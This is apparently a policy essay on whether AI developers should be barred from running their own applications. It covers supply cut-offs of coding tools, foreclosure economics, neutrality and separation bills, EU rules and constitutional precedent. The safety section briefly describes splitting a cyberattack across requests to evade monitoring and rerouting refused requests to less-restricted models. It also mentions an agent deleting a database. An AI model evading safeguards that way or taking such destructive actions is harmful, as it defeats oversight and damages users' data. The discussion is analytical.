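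That is better evidence of a supplier favouring one customer over another than anything in the Windsurf or Cursor disputes. But the supplier was a cloud company, so the finding supports separating cloud companies from model developers more directly than it supports separating model developers from applications. The FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, was more forceful in the press release, saying that the partnerships can "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". By August 2025, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke considered the report's significance under the Trump administration uncertain (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

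These incidents show that developers can restrict application makers at short notice and sometimes do so for competitive reasons, but not how often this happens. Journalists hear about disputes involving well-known companies, and nobody has counted the supply contracts that run without trouble or the small start-ups that lost access without complaining publicly. Most of the known cases also involve coding tools, where developers compete with their customers most directly. The incidents also don't show how many founders decided against building a product because a supplier might cut them off. In the Windsurf, OpenCode and Cursor disputes, the developer restored some form of access or never removed it. This is evidence against lasting exclusion, but it doesn't compensate anyone who lost customers in the meantime.

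### How far application makers depend on developers

Ramzanali and Wheeler report that nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 class of the start-up programme Y Combinator built their businesses on AI from the beginning. Nearly all of them relied on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Ramzanali and Rajan report that the three largest models accounted for 86 percent of the market in coding.

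A start-up with three suppliers is less exposed than a start-up with one, as long as it can switch between them quickly. Cursor was well protected against losing OpenAI. It already offered Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX, on every plan, and Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor after OpenAI's announcement, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. Claude already handled a large share of Cursor's usage, according to the same article, so a cut-off by Anthropic would have been much more serious.

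Windsurf's experience suggests that an application company often depends on a developer only until it can arrange a replacement. In 2025 Windsurf could buy Claude from other hosts, but it couldn't arrange enough capacity in less than a week, and some of its users left for competitors. It now lets users choose from more than 20 models. Cursor, by contrast, had eleven weeks' notice. A law requiring three months' notice before any cut-off would therefore remove part of a developer's power with few drawbacks, while leaving it free to sell applications. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that Europe's rules on switching between cloud providers protect customers who leave a provider but not those whom a provider drops.

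Notice helps less when no other model can do the work. For example, a start-up that sells automated security testing might need the only model that can find a certain kind of flaw. Until another model can find it too, three months' notice only delays the harm.

### When cutting off a rival pays

Suppose that a developer makes a profit of $4 a month on each user it serves through a rival's application and $10 on each user of its own. If it cuts the rival off, it loses $4 on every one of the rival's users and gains $10 on each one who switches to its own product. If a share s of them switch, the change in its profit per user is

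10s − 4

The developer gains if more than 40 percent of the rival's users switch to it (s > 0.4). This threshold is the wholesale profit divided by the retail profit. If the wholesale profit were $9 and the retail profit $10, more than 90 percent would have to switch.

The share of users who switch depends on why they chose the rival's tool. Those who wanted the developer's model will probably follow it, while those who like the editor can stay and choose another model. On these figures, OpenAI would have profited from cutting off Cursor only if two in five of the people using its models there had moved to Codex, even though Claude and Grok were still available in Cursor. That seems unlikely, and it may help explain why OpenAI gave up the plan.

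After a rival is cut off, some of its users may keep buying the model directly with their own API keys. This softens the cut-off for them, but it also reduces the profit the developer loses and so lowers the threshold. If 30 percent do so and the developer still earns $4 on each, it loses wholesale profit on only the other 70 percent, and the threshold falls to 28 percent.

The reaction of other customers discourages a developer from cutting off a rival. Suppose that the rival has 1 million users, half of whom would switch to the developer's product, and that the developer would gain $1 for each of the rival's users, or $1 million a month. If the cut-off also frightens away other application makers with a total of 250,000 users, the developer loses $1 million in wholesale profit, which cancels the gain. A developer with a large wholesale business therefore has more to lose from a reputation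 for cutting customers off. Anthropic, for example, offered to supply more computing to Cursor, even though Cursor competed with Claude Code.

Scarce computing capacity strengthens the incentive to cut off a rival. If a developer is turning away customers for its own $10 product, it can give them the capacity that now serves the rival's users at $4. The cut-off then pays even if none of the rival's users switch. Anthropic's statement that it lacked the capacity to serve Windsurf therefore does not rule out a competitive motive, because a company short of capacity will tend to favour its more profitable customers.

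Some economists would object that the developer could charge the rival more instead of cutting it off. If half of the rival's users would switch, the developer would gain $5 per user by cutting the rival off, so it does better to keep supplying the rival at any profit above $5. A rival with a better product might well pay that, in which case the two companies should reach a deal and users would keep both products. This objection is strongest when the companies can bargain individually and neither expects to threaten the other later. But application makers can become developers. In Channel Insider's *SpaceX Completes $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor*, Cursor says that SpaceX's computers will let it build stronger models of its own. A developer that expects this may give up wholesale profit now to avoid strengthening a future competitor.

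SpaceX could also bargain in ways that a start-up can't. It rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, and TechCrunch reported that Anthropic alone pays it $1.25 billion a month. An AI developer will hesitate to harm a customer that also supplies its computing capacity. The incentive to foreclose is therefore probably strongest against small application makers, whose treatment is least likely to be reported.

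### Whether milder rules would catch the harm

A neutrality rule works best against open refusals to supply. Windsurf knew it had lost access, could prove it and could have complained to a regulator the same day. Ramzanali and Rajan believe their rule would have prevented the cut-off. Separation alone would not have, because a developer that only sells wholesale may still refuse customers unless another rule requires it to serve them. Sitaraman therefore describes non-discrimination rules as a complement to separation.

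Supporters of separation have a stronger point when they warn that developers can degrade a service without telling users. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the model silently passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable one. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that people learned of this from the system card, a 319-page document of safety disclosures. A day after the release, following complaints, the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to tell users whenever it downgraded a request. It kept the restriction, citing national security and its terms of service, which forbid customers from using its models to create competing AI systems.

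The episode shows that a developer can lower quality for selected topics without an obvious sign. Disclosure worked in this case, since the document led to complaints that changed the policy. But outsiders found the downgrade only because Anthropic had described it, and a developer that wanted to harm a rival application would presumably not disclose what it was doing. This downgrade also applied to people building AI, whom a developer would still want to hinder even if it were barred from selling applications.

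Regulators could detect some kinds of degradation by testing. Suppose that replies take 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, and that an auditor suspects a developer of making a rival's users wait half a second longer than its own. Sending about 1,600 requests through each route would give the auditor an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. The test would be inexpensive if the law gave the auditor access to both routes. A drop in quality that affects only one rare kind of legal question would be far harder to find, because the auditor would have to guess which questions to ask.

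Price discrimination is harder to hide but also harder to judge. If a heavy user of a coding agent consumes $60 of tokens a month at API prices and the developer sells its own agent for a flat $20, an independent tool that buys through the API would lose $40 a month on each such customer by matching that price. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. A regulator can test for it without seeing the developer's internal accounts, by checking whether the retail price covers the wholesale price plus the cost of running the application. The test is harder to apply to flat-rate plans because they pool light and heavy users. If the average subscriber consumes $12 of tokens, the $20 plan may pass even though independent tools, which tend to attract heavy users, can't compete. A margin squeeze is the most troubling interpretation of Anthropic's separate credit for outside tools, although a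 tool's inefficient use of the servers could justify some difference in price.

A neutrality rule is least effective against misuse of information. A developer may give its own application team early access to new models. It may also learn from API traffic which features of a rival's product are popular, and copy them. Sitaraman reports that venture capitalists speak of a "kill zone" in which the likelihood that a dominant firm will copy or buy a company discourages investment. Functional separation would make such leaks easier to trace, but only structural separation would remove the owner's reason to pass the information on.

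How well a separation law works depends on how strictly it defines ownership. According to Ramzanali and Rajan, OpenAI's start-up fund plans to invest nearly $300 million in AI companies and has invested in Harvey, a legal-technology firm that uses OpenAI's models. If OpenAI sold ChatGPT but kept its stake in Harvey, it would still have a reason to favour Harvey over other legal-technology companies. The law would have to limit such investments too, and start-ups would then lose one of their sources of capital.

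### What users would lose

Barring AI developers from applications could raise prices through double marginalisation, in which two companies with market power each add a profit margin to the same product. Suppose buyers want 100 − P units at a price of P, and each unit costs 20 to supply. A single company that makes both the model and the application makes a profit of (P − 20)(100 − P), which is highest at a price of 60, where it sells 40 units.

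Now suppose the developer sells the model at a wholesale price w to a single application maker with no other costs. The application maker maximizes its profit by charging users (100 + w)/2, and at that price it buys (100 − w)/2 units. The developer earns (w − 20)(100 − w)/2, which is greatest at w = 60. The application maker then charges 80, and users buy only 20 units. The two companies together earn less than the integrated company did, and users pay a third more.

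The second margin shrinks as more application makers compete. If many sell equally good products, competition forces each to sell at its cost, which is the wholesale price. The developer still charges 60, so users pay 60 again. The table adds a case with five application makers, each choosing how much to sell given what the others sell. Buyers' surplus is what users would be willing to pay minus what they do pay.

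| Who sells | Price to users | Units sold | Combined profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One integrated company | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |
| One developer and one application maker | 80 | 20 | 1,200 | 200 |
| One developer and five application makers | 67 | 33 | 1,556 | 556 |
| One developer and many application makers | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |

Separation never brings the price below 60 in this example, because it leaves the developer's monopoly in place. Users can gain only if independent companies produce better or more varied applications than the developer would have allowed. If the application market is competitive, separation does not raise prices, but the developer also has little to gain from cutting off application makers, because it already collects the full monopoly profit of 1,600 through the wholesale price.

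The incentive to foreclose returns when something holds the wholesale price down, such as competition from other developers or a regulator's price limit. In the earlier example, the developer made $4 wholesale but $10 retail, so it wanted to move users to retail. The argument for a bar is therefore most convincing when developers compete hard enough to keep API prices low but application makers still can't easily replace a particular model. That case is narrower than a simple monopoly, but it may describe some coding tools quite well.

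A contract with a fixed fee can also remove the second margin. If the developer sold each unit at its cost of 20 and charged the application maker a fixed annual fee, the application maker would set a price of 60, and the fee would divide the profit of 1,600 between them. But a start-up with uncertain sales may be unable to afford the fee, and a neutrality rule might require the developer to offer the same fee to customers of very different sizes.

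The size of the price effect would depend on the product. Programmers can choose among many coding tools, so a second margin on those tools would probably be small. But if a law made OpenAI sell ChatGPT, the new owner would have one of the world's most popular AI applications and would buy its main input from a developer that also has market power. That situation is closer to the case with a price of 80.

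Integration can also improve the product. A developer can train a model on the tasks that its coding agent handles badly, and change the agent as soon as a new model behaves differently. IDC expects the dispute over Cursor to push the industry towards tighter integration. Separate companies can do some of this work under contract. Cursor and SpaceX released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, before their merger took effect, but they had already agreed to merge, so each could share its secrets with less risk than two independent companies would have faced. Windsurf took the opposite view in 2025, arguing that its product's value lay in its design and its understanding of users' code as well as the model.

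SpaceX's willingness to pay $60 billion for Cursor doesn't prove that the merger benefits customers, because control over customers is valuable to a developer even if those customers gain nothing. The price may reflect a better product, but Cursor also gave SpaceX access to a large group of expert programmers, which WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) calls a likely part of its appeal.

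Barring developers from applications would also reduce the revenue that pays for training. According to Ramzanali and Rajan, OpenAI and Anthropic lost billions of dollars even with their subscription income. In the foreclosure example, a developer that had to serve all its users through other companies would earn $4 on each instead of $10. It might raise its wholesale price to make up the difference, passing part of the cost of separation to the application makers that the law was meant to help, or it might train less expensive models. Both are losses, and nobody has measured the gain in innovation expected from separation in AI. A neutrality rule with a notice period would address the Windsurf case with smaller losses, so it makes sense to try that first and to keep separation for harms that auditors prove unable to detect.

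### Safety when developers only sell wholesale

A developer that runs its own chatbot knows which account sent each message and can follow a user's behaviour over months. A developer that only sells model access to application makers may see just a stream of requests from each application's servers. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack could split the work across several requests or several applications that use the same model. If the developer becomes suspicious, it may be unable to tell which user is responsible, and would then have to ask the application maker for help or cut off the whole application.

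This objection already applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, which supply models wholesale to thousands of applications, so a bar would extend an existing problem to more users. A wholesaler can also keep prompts and outputs for review, as Anthropic does for some of its models on every platform that offers them. Sitaraman suggests adapting banking's "know your customer" rules, so that model suppliers would have to find out who is using their services, and having applications register with the model they use. If each end user had a registered identifier, the developer could block one person without affecting the others. People would lose some privacy, because a company they never chose to deal with could track them across applications.

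Companies may also cite safety when they have other reasons for refusing a customer. OpenAI said that its growing accountability for the use of Astra contributed to its decision about Cursor, and that it relies on special contracts to ensure safety with a partner as large as SpaceX. Musk's admission about xAI gave it a reasonable basis for distrust. But its notice described broken contracts and no dangerous use, and OpenAI would have let the same programmers keep using its existing models in Cursor with their own keys. That arrangement is safer in one respect, because key holders deal with OpenAI directly. A regulator would still struggle to separate concern about misuse from concern about helping a competitor. This problem arises with or without a bar, since Ramzanali and Rajan's neutrality rule would also allow exceptions for security risks.

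Another difficulty is that a ban would split responsibility for failures between companies. If a coding agent deletes a customer's database, the application maker may blame the model's judgement, while the developer blames the instructions and permissions that the application maker supplied. A company that makes both can investigate the whole failure and fix whichever part caused it, but two companies may not share the necessary records without a lawsuit. Legislators could reduce the problem by assigning duties in advance, such as making the developer responsible for testing the model and the application maker responsible for limiting what it can access. A clear division might even work better than the present arrangement, in which developers sometimes run the application and sometimes only supply the model.

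Application makers can weaken a safeguard without meaning to. When Fable 5 declines a request through the API, Anthropic returns a reason. A tool that offers several models could automatically send the declined request to another developer's model with looser limits. An independent company that wants its product to work every time has a reason to build that feature, but Anthropic has no reason to build it into Claude Code.

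Competition among applications could also affect safety. Vipra and Korinek argue that competitive pressure may lead developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research, while a more concentrated market may help them take the full risks into account. Separation wouldn't change the number of developers, but it might increase the pressure on them, because each would depend entirely on application makers that can switch models quickly and will want the newest one.

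The most serious objection is that a bar could lead developers to withhold their best models. A developer can sell access to its best model or keep it for its own research, and a bar lowers the reward for selling without lowering the value of internal use. On the earlier figures, a developer limited to wholesale supply would earn up to 60 percent less per user. Under an outright ban on running AI services, it would earn only licence fees from a release. In November 2026, Axios reported in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" that staff at the two companies were already debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If developers withheld their models, a few companies would be using powerful systems that fewer outsiders could examine.

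But the staff in that report were worried about safety, and no law had reduced their companies' income. Anthropic had likewise held back its Mythos-class models in April 2026, partly because it considered them too dangerous to release, and sold Fable 5 two months later when it was more confident in its safeguards. Profit is evidently one of several influences on whether developers release a model. A wholesale-only rule would also leave developers a large market, so it should affect that choice much less than an outright ban would.

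Lawmakers more worried about internal use could restrict it directly. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed after the Fable 5 dispute that the lab with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else gets access. This would be almost the reverse of a bar on developers, because it would push a leading lab to sell its model widely and limit the lab's private use of it. Enforcing the rule would require inspectors inside the company, because customers can't see how a lab uses its own models.

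## Proposed rules for AI developers and their constitutional limits

None of the main American or European proposals on competition in AI would expressly bar a developer from selling its own chatbot. The mildest would regulate how developers treat the companies they supply. Stricter ones would separate AI models from cloud computing, or from search engines and social media, and could remove some chatbots from the market as a side effect.

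### The neutrality statute

Ramzanali and Rajan's draft statute would ban unreasonable discrimination by any company that offers a foundation model, their term for a general-purpose model. They base the ban on section 202 of the Communications Act of 1934, which applied to telephone companies. It covers favours to the developer's investors as well as to businesses the developer owns or has invested in. Anthropic, for example, could not give Amazon better terms than a similar customer with no stake in Anthropic.

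Courts would have to decide which customers are similar. If a developer set the minimum order for its fastest service so high that only its own coding tool qualified, a rival would probably sue.

The draft also forbids five specific practices:

- selling access to a model in a bundle with a product that the model doesn't require
- favouring affiliated companies when computing capacity is scarce
- charging customers for switching models or using several at once
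- using non-public business information from another company's application to compete with it
- making access conditional on any of these practices

The clause on scarce capacity would stop a developer from taking computing power away from a rival's users to serve its own, more profitable ones. The bundling clause may go further than Ramzanali and Rajan intend, since they never propose to keep developers out of applications. Developers commonly sell a monthly subscription that combines a model with a chatbot and a coding tool. Because a model can run without either, a strict court could treat the subscription as a forbidden bundle.

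The draft also has exceptions that let developers refuse companies that a foreign adversary controls or that appear on government sanctions or security lists. Ramzanali and Rajan want another exception for fraud and security risks, but the clause they drafted doesn't create one. Read literally, it relieves developers of any duty to protect against malicious activity, when it should permit them to protect against it. A legislature could easily fix the wording, but until it did, a developer that cut off a suspected hacker could not rely on the clause.

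The draft leaves enforcement open, mentioning the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), state attorneys general and private lawsuits as possibilities. Ramzanali and Rajan think the FTC could try to impose neutrality under its existing powers, but they expect that to end in litigation and prefer an act of Congress. They add that states might pass similar laws, as California did for broadband in 2018.

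### Separating models from the cloud

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) includes a draft bill that would apply a separation rule one layer below AI developers, to cloud companies. Twelve months after the bill became law, a company that rents out computing infrastructure, or a platform for running software, could no longer own a business that develops, sells or uses AI models, AI applications or online software. It could still use AI to improve its own operations. Nobody could work for both a cloud company and a business it had to give up.

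The ban extends to partial ownership. Under the bill, a company controls another if it holds 25 percent of the stock. A stake of any size is a forbidden "beneficial interest" if it lets the holder see competitively sensitive information or influence strategy. Amazon and Google would probably have to restructure or sell their stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft its stake in OpenAI, because the FTC's staff found that such investors received confidential information.

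Ramzanali sets no minimum size because he sees no meaningful participation by small businesses in the cloud market. Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* would apply separation only to dominant technology companies. Ramzanali exempts companies that use their data centres only for themselves, and accepts that this lets Meta remain integrated.

Under this bill, an AI developer that rents its computers from other companies could keep its whole business, and those companies would no longer compete with it. But a developer that rents computers to others, such as SpaceX, might have to choose between businesses. If SpaceX's rentals to Anthropic and Google are cloud computing, it would have to give up either the rentals or its AI business. The bill uses a federal agency's definition of cloud computing as on-demand access to a shared pool of resources, so a long lease on an entire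 data centre might not count.

### The National AI Charter Act

On 1 October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, released a framework under which every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States. She based it on the national bank charter, according to her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), she said she wants to separate AI companies from the large technology companies so that AI "isn't baked into the core Internet platforms everyone uses", and she expects other models to emerge as a result.

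Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. A company with a charter would have to stay out of search engines and social networks, and it could not own a bank, a retailer, a drug company or a business in certain other industries. The framework would also ban overlapping boards, cross-shareholdings and exclusive bundling deals.

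Jayapal has not yet introduced a bill, and the framework does not define "AI company". A bank that trains its own model to detect fraud might count as one, and would then have to give up either the model or the bank. The framework also states no exemption for private data centres. On an ordinary reading, Meta would have to separate its models from its data centres. If owning infrastructure alone makes a company an AI company, Meta would also have to separate both from Facebook and Instagram.

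Amazon has its headquarters in Jayapal's district. When asked at a conference on 1 December whether Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud division, would have to sell either its infrastructure or its AI systems, she said it would (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). Selling one might not be enough. If Amazon sold the cloud and kept its Nova models, it would be an AI company that also owns a very large retail business. If it sold the models and kept the cloud, the answer would again depend on whether infrastructure alone makes a company an AI company. It is also unclear whether Amazon's Bedrock service, which runs other developers' models on Amazon's computers, would count as infrastructure or as an AI system.

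Jayapal proposed something similar in her Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021, which would have stopped dominant online platforms from owning businesses that gave them a conflict of interest. The House Judiciary Committee approved it, but it never became law. Under that bill, as Ramzanali describes it, the FTC would have decided platform by platform, while the charter would apply to every AI company from the start.

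Its prospects improved in November, when Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But President Trump has publicly opposed legislative restrictions on the AI industry (Common Dreams, *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*). Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat agreed, supporters would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

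Other recent bills address safety and ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would require government authorisation to develop or distribute certain advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Sanders also wants a one-time tax of 50 percent on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares to a public fund, as PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) reports. If that passed, any law barring publicly owned companies from running AI services would have to specify whether it covered half-public developers. In Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a staff member who worked on another draft describes it as focused on catastrophic risks and near-term effects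 on workers.

### The EU's Digital Markets Act

The European Union's Digital Markets Act already regulates companies that control access to digital markets. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies that provide one of ten listed kinds of service, such as search engines, social networks, virtual assistants and cloud computing. A gatekeeper may compete with its business customers, but it may not rank its own products above theirs or use their non-public data against them. The European Commission can order a gatekeeper to sell a business only after repeated violations.

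The EU's Digital Markets Act does not list generative AI among the services it covers. In April 2026 the European Commission published its first assessment of the law, *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). The Commission chose not to add generative AI, according to Machine Herald's *EU Commission Declares DMA Fit for Purpose in First Statutory Review* (2026), a news article written by an AI model. This omission favours newcomers. A white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics notes that the law may cover AI features that gatekeepers add to their existing services. An independent AI application is exempt, however large it becomes, unless it fits one of the listed categories.

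The Commission has two ways to narrow the gap without changing the list. One is to designate cloud services. In late 2025 it began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's, and its review made AI and cloud computing enforcement priorities, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The other way is to treat a chatbot as a search engine. On 31 August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as one under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which deals with illegal content and risks to users. It called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites", and ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold of 45 million. Vermeulen and Lemoine, who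 wrote *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), had argued for this classification three years earlier. The Digital Markets Act uses almost the same definition of a search engine, but the Commission would have to decide separately whether to apply it.

### One company under four sets of rules

Suppose a company called Tarn trains its own model and sells access to it through an API. It also sells a $20-a-month subscription that includes a coding tool and a chatbot that can search the web. It rents all its computers. The table shows how each set of rules would affect Tarn.

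| Rules | Model and API | Chatbot | Coding tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality statute | Tarn must publish its prices and serve similar customers on similar terms | Legal, but the $20 package may be a forbidden bundle | Legal, but Tarn can't give it scarce capacity ahead of rivals |
| Cloud separation | No change | No change | No change |
| National AI Charter Act | Legal with a charter | Legal with a charter, but web search may be forbidden | Legal with a charter |
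| Digital Markets Act | No duties, unless the API counts as a cloud service | Possible duties if the Commission treats it as a search engine | No duties |

The ranking of these proposals from mild to strict depends on the company. Cloud separation would break up Amazon but would not affect Tarn, which would find the neutrality statute much more burdensome. If Tarn built a data centre for its own use, the cloud bill would still not affect it, but the charter might force it to sell either the data centre or the model. If it then rented half the data centre to other companies, it would probably violate the cloud bill as well.

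Of these proposals, the charter comes closest to barring a developer's own application, through its effect on the chatbot. Jayapal is targeting the established platforms, and she presumably means to stop Google from building Gemini into its search engine. But if American courts classified chatbots as the Commission does, a ban on search would also cover ChatGPT. OpenAI could comply by removing web search, but ChatGPT would then be much worse at answering questions about recent events. The ban on retail raises a similar problem for any chatbot that buys things for its users and takes a commission.

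None of the four proposals would restrict Tarn to selling wholesale. A legislator could do that by copying the ownership clause from the cloud bill and replacing "cloud service provider" with "foundation model provider". The clause would then forbid developers from owning a business that sells AI applications. It would be easy to draft but much harder to apply.

### Is a chatbot with tools a model or an application?

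The neutrality statute and the cloud bill use almost identical definitions. A model is a component that uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to turn inputs into outputs. This definition covers spam filters as well as ChatGPT's underlying model. An AI application is any software that relies even partly on a model or its outputs.

Those definitions work for a simple request, where text goes into a model and a reply comes out, but they work badly for current services. When a customer's software sends a question to an API, the developer's servers may search the web, run a short program and give the results back to the model before returning an answer. The software that manages these steps relies on a model's outputs, so under them it is an application. A wholesale-only rule would therefore forbid the API, which is the wholesale product. Excluding tools from the API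 would solve that problem, but every start-up would then have to build its own tools.

A line between models and applications can also restrict developers too little. Developers increasingly train models to choose and use tools by themselves. If nearly all of a chatbot's abilities are in the model's weights, the application is little more than a text box on a web page. A developer barred from applications could sell raw access to its model and let someone else publish the text box for free. Users would hardly notice, and independent application makers would gain nothing.

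The cloud bill's definition of a cloud platform could also create a problem for Tarn, because it covers services where customers run their own programs with the provider's tools. If Tarn let its API customers do this, it might become a cloud provider, and cloud providers are barred from owning a model.

Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* explains that European regulators avoid some of these difficulties by classifying a service by what it does, not by its label. This approach suits a law that imposes duties, because a hybrid service can be subject to the duties of two categories at once. It suits a ban less well, because somebody still has to decide whether a service that is partly a permitted model and partly a forbidden application may operate.

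Defining the restriction by customer would probably work better. The law could let developers sell to businesses that resell or build on the model, and forbid sales to consumers. Contracts and billing records would usually show which kind of customer was buying. Programmers who buy API access for personal use would still be hard to classify, but that is a smaller problem than deciding whether every new feature belongs to the model.

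### Singling out companies and forcing sales

Even a clearly drafted bar from Congress might be unconstitutional. Companies have challenged earlier restrictions under three parts of the Constitution, and two of these challenges look weak when applied to AI.

One constitutional objection rests on the ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 named the Bell companies, the regional telephone monopolies created by the break-up of AT&T, and restricted their entry into markets such as long-distance calls. A federal judge in Texas ruled that this was a bill of attainder, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the decision in *SBC v. FCC* (1998). It found that the restrictions were economic regulation of companies that controlled local networks, not punishment.

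The neutrality statute and the cloud bill name no companies, so they are safer than the law upheld in *SBC*. Jayapal's framework doesn't seem to name any either, though her office speaks of taking back the large technology companies' "ill-gotten gains". Amazon's lawyers would quote that phrase as evidence that Congress meant to punish, but it probably wouldn't be enough, since judges look mainly at what a law does and want clear evidence of such intent.

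A forced sale could also be challenged under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. But a company that has to sell a business keeps the proceeds. Ramzanali argues that shareholders might even gain, because investors often value a conglomerate at less than the sum of its parts and some customers avoid buying cloud services from a competitor.

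He may be too optimistic about a twelve-month deadline, which would put three of the world's largest cloud businesses on the market at the same time. If one of them is worth $100 billion but the only buyer offers $70 billion, its owners would lose 30 percent. That is a serious loss, but in *Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926) the Supreme Court upheld a zoning law that the landowner said had cut the value of its land by about 75 percent. The parent company could also avoid needing a buyer by giving its shareholders stock in the separated business.

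The closest precedent for a wholesale-only rule comes from the petrol market. During the shortage of 1973, Maryland officials heard that oil companies were supplying their own filling stations ahead of independent ones. The state then barred oil producers and refiners from running filling stations. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the law without requiring Maryland to prove that the ban would improve competition. An AI developer that favours its own coding tool when chips are short behaves much as those oil companies allegedly did. If AI applications are legally like filling stations, a legislature could very likely bar developers from running them.

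### When the service is speech

Unlike petrol, a chatbot's answers may be speech, so the First Amendment is the most serious constitutional obstacle to barring AI developers from running AI services directly.

A 1984 federal law barred telephone companies from selling television programmes to customers in their own service areas. Congress feared that telephone companies would use their networks and telephone revenue to drive cable companies out of business. In *Chesapeake and Potomac v. United States* (1994), the Fourth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for laws that restrict speech for reasons unrelated to its content. Such a law must serve an important purpose without restricting substantially more speech than necessary. The court accepted the law's purpose but struck it down because Congress could have let telephone companies choose the programmes on some channels and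 required them to lease the rest to others. The Supreme Court set the ruling aside in 1996, after Congress had repealed the ban, so it is not binding precedent, but AI developers could still cite its reasoning.

The Bell companies lost in *BellSouth v. FCC* (1998). For four years, the 1996 act let them publish news and other information electronically over their own networks only through a separate affiliate or a joint venture. The appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld this restriction because the companies could still publish and Congress had a plausible reason to fear that they would abuse their control of local telephone lines.

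These two cases favour functional separation of AI developers over a ban. Making OpenAI run ChatGPT through a separate unit for a few years would resemble the law that survived in *BellSouth*, while taking ChatGPT away from OpenAI would resemble the one that failed in *Chesapeake*. A law could also make developers reserve a share of their computing capacity for independent applications, similar to what the Fourth Circuit suggested for channels.

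All this assumes that a chatbot's output is speech, which American courts have not settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her son's suicide. In May 2025, early in the case, a federal judge in Florida said she was not yet prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. But she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts.

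The Supreme Court has come close to the question only once, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), when most of the justices treated a social network's choices about which posts to display as protected expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed, but asked in a separate opinion whether the protection would weaken if a company let an AI system make those choices. Developers can reply that their staff make a kind of editorial choice when they spend months shaping how a model answers. That argument is stronger for a chatbot that discusses politics than for an agent that moves files around a programmer's computer. Developers of such agents could still cite *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which the Sixth Circuit held that computer code is protected speech.

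The Supreme Court's TikTok decision shows that a forced sale can survive a First Amendment challenge. In January 2025 the Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or stop operating it in the United States. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny. But they relied on the danger that China could collect data on about 170 million Americans, so a law to protect competition among coding tools would need a different justification.

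Jayapal's framework would bar AI companies from owning banks or drug companies. That restricts ordinary business, so courts would probably uphold it as readily as they upheld Maryland's ban on oil companies running filling stations. Keeping AI companies out of search and social media would be much harder to defend, because it would shut them out of two of the main ways of publishing anything. The neutrality statute is the safest of the American proposals, since it would control only the terms on which developers sell access and leave them free to train their models to answer as they like. It also makes a ban harder to defend if courts treat chatbots as speech, because the government would have to explain why neutrality was not enough. That would be much easier if it had already tried a neutrality rule and the rule had failed.

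## What past separations of networks from services achieved

American officials spent much of the twentieth century trying to stop AT&T from using its telephone network to win other markets. In the early 1970s, AT&T's Bell System provided more than 85 percent of the country's local telephone service and a similar share of its long-distance service. Its subsidiary Western Electric had 82 percent of the market for telephone equipment. Between 1956 and 1996, courts and regulators tried free patent licences, bans on entering other markets, functional separation, neutrality rules and a break-up. They adopted some strict rules because milder ones had failed, and dropped others because they cost too much. Anyone proposing to bar AI developers from applications would face the same choices.

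### Free patents and a market bar

The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1949 for monopolising telephone equipment. AT&T's local Bell companies had exclusive supply contracts with Western Electric, and AT&T refused to license its patents to competing manufacturers. The department wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric, but the Eisenhower administration was less interested in breaking up companies. Its antitrust chief, Stanley Barnes, had inherited 144 active cases and wanted to resolve them quickly. According to History of Computer Communications, an online history, his officials told AT&T they might settle without a break-up.

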